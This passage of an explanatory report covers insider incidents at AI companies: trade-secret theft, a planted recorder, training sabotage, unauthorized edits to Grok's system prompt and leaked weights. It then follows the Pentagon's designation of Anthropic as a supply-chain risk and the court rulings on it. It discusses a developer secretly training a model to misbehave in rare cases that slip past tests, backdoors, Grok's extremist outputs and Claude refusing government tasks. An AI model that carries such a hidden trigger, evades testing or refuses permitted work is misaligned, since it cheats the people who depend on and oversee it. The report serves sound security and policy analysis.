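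Other employees may react before the facts are known. Wang wrote that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". OpenAI says this is the wrong lesson, but because it has not described the misconduct, its staff can't easily tell which conversations are safe. Some may stop talking to outsiders altogether, which would reduce leaks but weaken the audits. Others may message reporters anonymously if they conclude that official contact with an auditor is just as dangerous.

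By late October, OpenAI was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors. These assessments require employees to discuss sensitive systems with outsiders, so disputes like Korbak's will become more common unless the contracts specify exactly who may share what with whom.

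## Thefts, sabotage and unauthorized changes at AI companies

OpenAI's dispute with its safety researchers concerns conversations, private phones and an executive's email, while other insider incidents at AI companies involve stolen files, a hidden recorder and a sabotaged training run. The table lists the most serious incidents made public by early December 2026, excluding the disputed dismissals of safety staff. The first column shows how far anyone outside the company has tested each accusation. A jury has heard only one of these cases, and in half of them the main official account is the company's statement.

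| Status | When | Who, and with what access | Act | Likely or alleged motive | Evidence on motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | 2022–2023 | Linwei Ding, Google engineer with access to supercomputer designs | Copied over 2,000 pages of secrets | Starting a company in China | Strong for ambition, too weak to prove intent to help China's government |
| Criminal charge | September 2026 | Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI engineer with no authority to enter the room | Allegedly hid a recorder in an executive conference room | None stated by prosecutors | Weak, with hints of career and national loyalty |
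| Civil claim | June–July 2024 | ByteDance intern with access to training systems | Allegedly sabotaged model training | Grievance over resources | ByteDance's word |
| Civil claim | July 2025 | Xuechen Li, xAI engineer with access to its code | Allegedly copied the code before joining OpenAI | Career | Circumstantial |
| Civil claim | 2026 | Former Apple staff who joined OpenAI | Allegedly took trade secrets | Career | Circumstantial |
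| Company statement | June 2022 | Blake Lemoine, Google engineer testing a chatbot | Published conversations with it | Belief that it was sentient | Strong, from his own public account |
| Company statement | March 2023 | Unknown person, apparently with research access to Meta's LLaMA | Posted the weights online | Unknown | None |
| Company statement | January 2024 | Employee of a Mistral customer with early access | Posted a model's weights online | Enthusiasm | Mistral's word |
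| Company statement | February 2025 | xAI employee able to edit Grok's instructions | Told Grok to ignore some criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump | Wanting to help | One executive's word |
| Company statement | May 2025 | Unnamed person able to edit Grok's instructions | Dictated Grok's answer on a political topic | Unknown | None |

### Linwei Ding's start-up

Linwei Ding joined Google in May 2019 and began stealing its files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The files described the chips and software that let Google's data centers train large AI models. He uploaded them to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the indictment, he avoided detection by pasting the text into a note-taking program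 on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading those.

In 2023, Ding founded a company, Zhisuan, and that November he pitched it to investors in Beijing. The Wire China (2026), which attended his trial, describes the pitch as an attempt to become the successful entrepreneur he dreamed of being. In December, less than two weeks before he resigned from Google, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

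Some signs point to a patriotic motive. Ding's presentations to investors stressed China's national AI policies, and he told a Shanghai government talent program that he planned to help China get internationally competitive computing power, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). But anyone raising money in China would have a commercial reason to say these things. The application and the Beijing pitch also came months after he uploaded the files.

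In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts also required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show this, but upheld the other seven. He found the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At trial, Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026).

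*AI Security Priorities* cites the conviction of Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI secrets for China's benefit, but since the ruling, the part of the verdict about benefiting China no longer stands. Ding is still a clear example of an insider who stole from an AI developer, and his best-documented motive is ambition.

On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Reality Winner, who mailed a single classified report to a news site, received a sentence more than five times as long under a different law. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus, the investment firm that had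 hosted Ding's pitch.

### Engineers who left for a rival

Xuechen Li worked on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In August 2025, xAI sued Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files to a personal device in July. He had already sold about $7 million of xAI shares by then, and he accepted a job at OpenAI around the same time. xAI says Li admitted to taking files and trying to hide it.

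Li's lawyer conceded at a September 2 hearing that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order but worried that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). Li by then also faced a criminal investigation. Invoking the right to silence is not evidence of guilt, but it leaves outsiders without Li's account of why he took the files, if he did. The timing points toward a career motive. An engineer who changes jobs might take code to impress a new employer, save time or keep a record of past work. xAI later sued OpenAI too, alleging that OpenAI had poached staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI said it had no interest in other labs' secrets.

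Apple made a similar complaint in July 2026, when it sued OpenAI over trade secrets that it says former employees took. One of those employees, Chang Liu, was an electrical engineer at Apple for eight years before joining OpenAI in January. Apple says he failed to return at least one work laptop, according to Fortune (2026).

Disputes like these are common wherever companies compete for engineers, and they would occur even if no one on staff held strong beliefs. AI labs may have more of them than most employers because they hire so heavily from one another.

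### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarizes the criminal complaint against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. Before the recorder appeared, he had allegedly used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, calendars and where executives worked. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife had asked how to build a continuous recorder and encrypt its memory card. On October 5, a camera filmed him in the room, apparently looking behind the television, and security staff found a second recorder in his unattended bag.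 The FBI arrested him four days later.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting, or trying to intercept, private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not said what he might have wanted to do with the recordings (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). They say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. In May, this person allegedly wrote "Saudi needs you more then the US!" and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial*). He had told the royal that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested.

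A court filing also alleges that he used an internal AI tool to search for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). These searches are the best available evidence of his motive. He could have been spying for a government that was negotiating with OpenAI, but the searches would also fit an ambitious engineer trying to make himself valuable to a future Saudi employer.

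If Alfozan did plant the recorder, his motive could have been national loyalty, his career or both, as seems to have been the case for Ali Alzabarah at Twitter. Alfozan's wait for his stock to vest suggests self-interest, though many spies have wanted both to serve a cause and to make money. Herbig might have coded such a case as divided loyalties. None of the evidence reported so far concerns beliefs about how AI should be developed.

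The claim that Alfozan was spying has found little support in court so far. Judge Alex Tse first kept him in jail, partly because the Saudi consulate had offered to pay whatever bond the court set. Alfozan's lawyers said he was weeks from becoming a US citizen and had bought his family's one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for paternity leave, more than two weeks before the recorder appeared. On November 24, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," the judge said (Holcman, 2026, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted $1 million bail after judge questions evidence*). In October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had presented the arrest as proof that winning the AI race was a national security matter.

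The defense says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was complete (Bot Mutiny, *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room*, 2026). They also allege that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential material (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). On November 25, they asked the court to send him back to jail, and a judge was due to hear the request on December 3 (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

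### Sabotage at ByteDance

The best-known accusation of sabotage at an AI developer comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, it confirmed that it had fired an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research model. According to online rumors, the intern had disrupted more than 8,000 processors and cost the company tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated and said its commercial products were unaffected. In November, it sued the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million.

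ByteDance said in an internal notice that the intern had tampered with code in June and July 2024 out of anger at how the team shared its resources. Chinese media reported that the intern denied responsibility and blamed someone else. ByteDance's explanation is therefore an allegation from one side of a lawsuit, but it is specific and fits the critical-path model, in which a bad experience at work often comes before the harm.

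A safety pessimist who wanted to slow down a lab might do what ByteDance says its intern did. The case suggests that such a person would not need to be senior and could interfere for weeks. It is not evidence that fear of AI is the usual motive for such interference.

### Two changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's maker gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, before a user's first message. Changing these instructions takes far less skill than altering the model and has an immediate effect. In February 2025, users found that the system prompt for Grok, xAI's chatbot, included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and that xAI reversed it once users pointed it out. He also said the employee had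 come from OpenAI and had not yet fully absorbed xAI's culture.

The change protected the company's owner and the president he then worked for. An employee might have made it out of political conviction, to please the boss (which Herbig would call ingratiation), or because Grok's answers about Musk had become embarrassing. Babuschkin's account is closest to the third, but he was defending the company at the time, and the employee has never publicly given another account.

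The second change came on May 14, 2025, when Grok began telling users about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa after they asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI said someone had modified Grok's instructions at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the person had bypassed its review process and broken its policies. It did not name the person, give a motive or announce any punishment.

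Musk, who was born in South Africa, had promoted the claim, so many people suspected that he or someone close to him was responsible. Nobody has shown this. Whoever made the change could equally have been a believer acting alone, an employee hoping to please Musk or a prankster trying to embarrass him. If a senior executive ordered the change, the incident would be closer to the danger Banerjee and Aarne describe, in which leaders change a model to serve their own purposes, than to a rogue employee's breach.

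A chatbot's extreme political statements reveal little about anyone's intentions, because it can produce them without anybody at the company wanting it to. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI attributed this to a software update that had made the chatbot imitate extremist posts, and did not blame an unauthorized change by an employee.

The two changes to Grok are still the closest public examples of what Emil Michael feared, an employee secretly altering a model that people rely on. Users noticed both quickly because the effects were crude. A subtle change made during training would be much harder to spot. After the second incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor the chatbot around the clock. These precautions should work much the same whether an employee is motivated by ideology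 or just playing a prank.

### Blake Lemoine and the chatbot

The clearest case of belief leading to an unauthorized disclosure at an AI company involved an unusual belief, that a chatbot was sentient. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced of this in 2022 while testing LaMDA, which the company had not released. He raised the claim with managers, who rejected it. Google put him on paid leave that June, and he then published conversations with the chatbot and told the Washington Post about it. He also said he had given documents to a US senator's office. Google fired him in July for repeatedly breaking its employment and data security rules.

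Lemoine acted openly and explained himself at length, so his motive is better established than anyone else's in the table. He objected internally first, as Hirschman would expect, and went public after that failed. His disclosure belongs on the disputed rung for leaks to the press. It did little damage because readers can't rebuild the model from a transcript.

The engineer, who was worried about the chatbot's welfare, doesn't obviously belong to any of the four groups that concern security writers: effective altruists, accelerationists, open-source advocates and safety pessimists. An employer that had screened its staff for these groups would probably have missed him.

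### Leaked model weights

Security writers worry most about theft of model weights. People have put restricted weights online at least twice, and neither leaker seems to have been an employee of the company that made the model.

Meta announced the first LLaMA models on February 24, 2023, and offered the weights to approved researchers for noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Someone else then proposed adding the link to Meta's web page for the code, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. Meta defended its decision to share the model with researchers and said some people had tried to get around its approval process.

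The leaker may have been an open-source advocate, since such a person would want everyone to have the weights. Money is an unlikely motive, because the leaker gave them away. But people also post forbidden files on 4chan to show off, to annoy a large company or for fun, and nobody has reliably identified the leaker. If the leaker did act on principle, they got much of what they wanted without further lawbreaking when Meta released the next version for most commercial uses that July.

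In January 2024, a model of unknown origin appeared online, and users noticed that it resembled the models of the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old model. He did not explain the employee's motive further. His public response was mild, and he joked that the uploader might consider giving Mistral credit.

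No publicly confirmed case involves an AI lab employee stealing the weights of an unreleased model out of conviction. This is more reassuring about some beliefs than others. A thief who wanted everyone to have a model would publish it, so the absence of leaked frontier weights online is fairly good evidence that open-source advocates at the leading labs have not stolen any. A foreign spy would keep the theft quiet, and so might someone who, like Theodore Hall, wanted a particular rival to have the technology. Outsiders could also mistake a safety pessimist's sabotage for an ordinary software fault.

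### How the labs have responded

The labs have begun to treat their own staff as a security problem, mainly because they fear foreign governments. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, according to a Financial Times investigation reported in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). An FBI veteran of nearly 24 years has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

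Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. It told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly, limits access and monitors for insider risk. In the filing for its stock-market listing, it said it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they joined. Neither risk depends on what lab staff believe about AI, because a false applicant never shared the company's mission and a devoted employee can give in to a threat against a relative.

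The investigation also mentions the Nvidia affair. US intelligence officials flagged Alice Huang, who had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and was formerly an executive at one of the chipmaker's customers, as a potential Chinese spy. *Jensen Huang Faces Two New Bombshells as Nvidia Scrutiny Grows* (Gooding, 2026) reports that his testimony to Congress suggested he knew little about the possible security problem. The case does not belong in the table, because the suspicion concerns someone close to an executive and Gooding describes no theft by Jensen Huang himself. But it has raised questions about how well the government helps companies resist spies. Military investigators say they are helping, while some executives call the exchange one-sided, according to *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington's defenses against tech espionage* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

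At OpenAI, some of the pressure for tighter security came from employees. Staff had complained about lax controls since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, five people told Reuters, according to AsiaOne. Employees had raised their concerns with senior leaders and the board, and some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. Anyone with access to the company's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work, including model weights, elsewhere under strict controls. In August 2026, the executive leading a new security effort reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to the problem.

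The employees' reasons for complaining are unknown, but their warnings resemble Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to the board about foreign spies. A lab that treated outspoken staff mainly as potential leakers could lose people who point out its weaknesses.

Restricting who can open a file or enter a room works against insiders whether they are motivated by belief or money. Monitoring what staff do with their access might have caught either Ding or Alfozan earlier, since Ding copied files in bulk and Alfozan allegedly asked a company tool about executives' movements. Anthropic's internal-risk team would learn much less by looking for strong opinions about AI, which colleagues such as Evan Hubinger already post in public.

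## The Pentagon's case that Anthropic's values made it a security risk

In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal label for suppliers who might tamper with the technology they sell. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blamed the company's ideology. This is the only known case in which a government acted on a form of the claim that strong beliefs make AI labs dangerous and courts ruled on the result.

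The Pentagon accused a company that stated its values openly, rather than an employee who hid disloyalty. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned on a podcast of a rogue developer who might "poison the model", but in his official papers he wrote about what Anthropic's leaders might do. The two dangers call for different precautions. A rogue developer would be betraying Anthropic too, so its managers would try to catch them. If the managers themselves ordered a change to the model, the Pentagon could not rely on the company's internal controls.

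### From two contract terms to a designation

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The company's terms for military customers always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. With those limits in place, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

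That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had both practical and moral reasons. He thought Claude could not yet fight autonomously without risking grave mistakes, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. The company also said that abandoning the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". In January 2026, Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. One of its section headings included the phrase "Out with Utopian Idealism".

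On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He said he would designate it a supply chain risk if it refused. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

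Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called the people there "Leftwing nut jobs". A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to strong-arm the military while "cloaked in the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". He said its true aim was to seize "veto power" over military operations. He told the Pentagon to designate the company and barred every military contractor from doing business with it. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose the ban on contractors.

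Officials then prepared the formal justification. Michael's four-page memorandum on the risk is dated March 2, the first working day after Hegseth's announcement. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3 and notified Anthropic on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. One, before Lin in California, challenged the designation made under a 2010 procurement law. The other challenged the designation made under a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. That law sends disputes straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed there.

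### The steps from values to sabotage

In his post, Hegseth accused Anthropic of holding the wrong ideology but did not explain how that would endanger a weapon or a computer network. Michael's memorandum and the government's later filings give that explanation.

1. Anthropic's leaders have firm views about how people should use AI, and they train Claude to follow principles they have chosen.
2. They turned down a contract term that covered only lawful uses, which suggested they would put their own judgment above the military's.
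3. They argued with the Pentagon in the press, and an Anthropic executive questioned a military use of Claude, so the Pentagon could no longer trust them.
4. Anthropic can change Claude, and AI models are opaque enough that the Pentagon might not notice a harmful change.
5. There was therefore a "substantial risk" that Anthropic would interfere with military operations or corrupt the model if it thought the Pentagon had crossed its limits.

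The first two steps describe Anthropic fairly, although a company can refuse a contract term without believing it has the right to override a customer who has agreed to different terms. The evidence for the third step is weaker. In December 2025, Anthropic offered to consider exceptions to its limits if the Pentagon called to ask for them. Michael cited this as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. He had good reason to reject the offer, because a commander in battle can't wait for a supplier's approval. But a company that planned to disable Claude secretly would have had little reason to make such an offer.

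The executive's question concerned a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court file linked the question to the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and said Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defense contractor, about its technology's role. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of Claude, and Michael has not identified anything Anthropic did to stop it.

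The government changed its account of the fourth step during the lawsuit. In his memorandum, Michael raised the possibility of "backdoors" and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. On March 17, he told the court that it was "reasonably likely" the company's leaders would do something of the kind. A week later, he dropped this claim in a second declaration and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Anthropic had presented evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems, and the government did not dispute this.

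The narrower fear, of a corrupted new version, is more plausible, because a developer who secretly trains a model to misbehave in rare circumstances might get it past ordinary tests. But the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it, and the government gave the court no evidence that this testing was inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. If so, opacity is a reason to inspect every supplier's models more closely, and the case against Anthropic in particular depends on the third step, distrust.

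Government lawyers also argued that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". Lin took this to concede that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms. On the government's reasoning, the company could do almost nothing to clear itself, because it might agree to cooperate while planning sabotage. An employer who treats an opinion as a sign of disloyalty puts employees in the same position.

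Joel Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, and his argument doesn't depend on suspecting sabotage. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it reserves control over lawful military uses of essential technology. Armed forces need to know in advance what their software will do, which is a good reason to buy from someone else, but that reason applies whether the supplier's limits come from ethics, legal caution or commercial interest.

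### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not a supplier's public position on contract terms. Even with the deference courts owe the government on national security, she found no "articulable basis" to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage. She wrote that the government had not explained its "inferential leap" from an open refusal and one question about an operation to the fear that Anthropic would sabotage a model.

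Lin thought the government's conduct also undermined its case. Michael had described Anthropic as a hostile company, then told Amodei two days later that a deal was close. In April, the government discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. The Pentagon had audited Anthropic's technology for malicious changes but did not claim to have found any. There is also no sign that the government relied on secret evidence, because it filed its entire record on the public docket.

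The Top Secret clearance is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Ana Montes and other spies also passed government vetting. But it does show that the Pentagon had known about Anthropic's two limits for years without treating them as a threat. Officials had similarly known about J. Robert Oppenheimer's communist ties long before they held those ties against him.

Lin also criticized how the Pentagon reached its decision. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Few companies would let a manager judge whether an employee was a spy while the two were in a dispute. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She left the Pentagon free to choose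 another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. The 2018 law is broader than the one Lin considered. It covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" or disrupt its use.

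Katsas gave the key words their ordinary dictionary meanings. He took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow", according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic in court. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks is manipulating the model to deny a function. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though he saw "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had "noble intentions".

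The majority then needed only modest evidence. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. One such case was probably at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some prompts in 2025. Lin had given that episode little weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Both judges may be right, since Lin was looking for evidence of malice, while Katsas needed only evidence that the software might refuse a task. The majority added that the argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

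Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. Katsas answered that the company shapes the model's behavior in each new version, and that the military can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". He is right that the Pentagon will want updates, but it decides when to install them and can test them first.

At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer had argued that a government unhappy with the model could just stop buying it, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. The majority thought the law let Hegseth make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's possible uses of Claude. It also rejected Anthropic's complaint that it got no advance notice, because the company had since had a chance to respond and had not changed Hegseth's mind.

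On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for advocating AI regulation. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding of retaliation, since Hegseth made both designations at the same time over the same dispute. But the courts do not directly conflict on the meaning of "supply chain risk". Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

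Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that by manipulation Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to Hegseth's demands and risking being designated a national security threat.

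Henderson's distinction resembles the difference between open dissent and sabotage by an employee. An employer who knows that an engineer refuses to work on a weapon can assign someone else. The majority set aside motive and secrecy, which put a supplier that announces its limits in the same legal category as one that hides a defect. The majority was interpreting a procurement law, but an employer who applied its definition to staff would treat conscientious objectors as saboteurs.

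On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it wanted to address differently in its own words. The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018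 law remains in force.

### What the rulings leave open about lab staff

Neither court decided whether employees with strong beliefs are more likely to leak, steal or sabotage, so a security officer can't cite either ruling as proof that such employees are dangerous or safe. Deciding that would have required evidence about what lab staff believe and how often they have misused their access, and the two rulings relied on other evidence. Lin decided that the Pentagon had no good reason to expect sabotage from one company, and Katsas, on the D.C. Circuit, decided that the company's reasons were legally irrelevant.

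A company's stated values are also a poor guide to what its staff will do. Anthropic's employees disagree among themselves, as Jacob Coxon's resignation showed, and an engineer could join for the salary without caring about the two limits. Employees who do care had little reason to tamper with Claude while Anthropic was publicly defending the limits. If Anthropic had given in, some might have felt it had broken an ideological contract with them. Most would presumably have complained or resigned, but pressing a lab to abandon its principles could make a rogue developer slightly more likely.

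The Pentagon would not have avoided such beliefs by changing suppliers. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, yet some of its employees joined Google employees in asking the D.C. Circuit to rule for Anthropic. They wrote in their personal capacities and filed their brief in March and again in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies filed a similar brief, warning that punishing Anthropic would "chill open deliberation" among the people best placed to understand how AI could cause a catastrophe.

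The 38 people who signed the brief are a tiny fraction of the industry and probably feel more strongly than most of their peers. Their filing still shows that sympathy for Anthropic's position extends to other companies, including direct competitors. The signers also dissented openly and lawfully, by asking a judge to overrule the government. If such views made employees dangerous, the Pentagon would need to worry about its other AI suppliers too.

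The only event in the case that looks like a breach by an Anthropic insider was a leak to the press. In a February 27 memo to employees, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. The Information published what it said was the text, in an article that the government dated to March 4. Nobody has publicly identified the source, who might have wanted to support Amodei or to embarrass him. According to Lin's order, Michael later cited the article in court against Anthropic, although it appeared the day after Hegseth signed the designation. He used it as evidence of Amodei's hostility and did not argue that the leak itself showed that Anthropic's staff were untrustworthy.

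## Comparing rates: how many staff hold strong beliefs and how many have acted

The Pentagon treated one company's values as a reason to expect sabotage, without showing how often people with such values commit it. Estimating that rate requires knowing what share of lab staff hold strong beliefs and how many have misused their access because of them. Both are hard to estimate because the best surveys cover AI researchers in general, and the cases are so few that reclassifying one or two changes the result.

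### How common the beliefs are

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked 4,260 researchers who had recently published AI papers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, such as human extinction, while 11% named malicious use and 9% named misinformation. The research group AI Impacts instead asked for probabilities in its 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Its question about extinction received 1,321 answers, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), and roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%.

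These results don't conflict. A researcher can think that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and still worry more about fraud or propaganda, which are already happening. But a security officer counting worried staff could get 3% from one question and 40% from the other. Neither figure measures the share of safety pessimists as defined here, because someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% doesn't think it likely.

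The surveys also provide little evidence about lab staff. Fewer than 8% of the people O'Donovan and colleagues invited took part in their survey, and 77% of those who did worked at universities or research organizations. They answered in mid-2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. Respondents at companies were more likely than the rest to think the public worries too much about AI's risks.

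Some prominent lab researchers are far more worried. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes much higher, and that Jacob Coxon's resignation post drew over 110 million views. Such statements show that some senior lab staff hold the belief, but not how many others do, since people who post about extinction are not a random sample of staff.

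Support for open release looks more common. Most of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues wanted advanced AI models to be open source, although the survey did not define "open source". The share is probably lower at labs that keep their models closed, because people who feel strongly about openness can work elsewhere. Even if support at those labs were only a quarter as high, many employees would disagree with their lab's policy, yet none is publicly known to have leaked a frontier model's weights.

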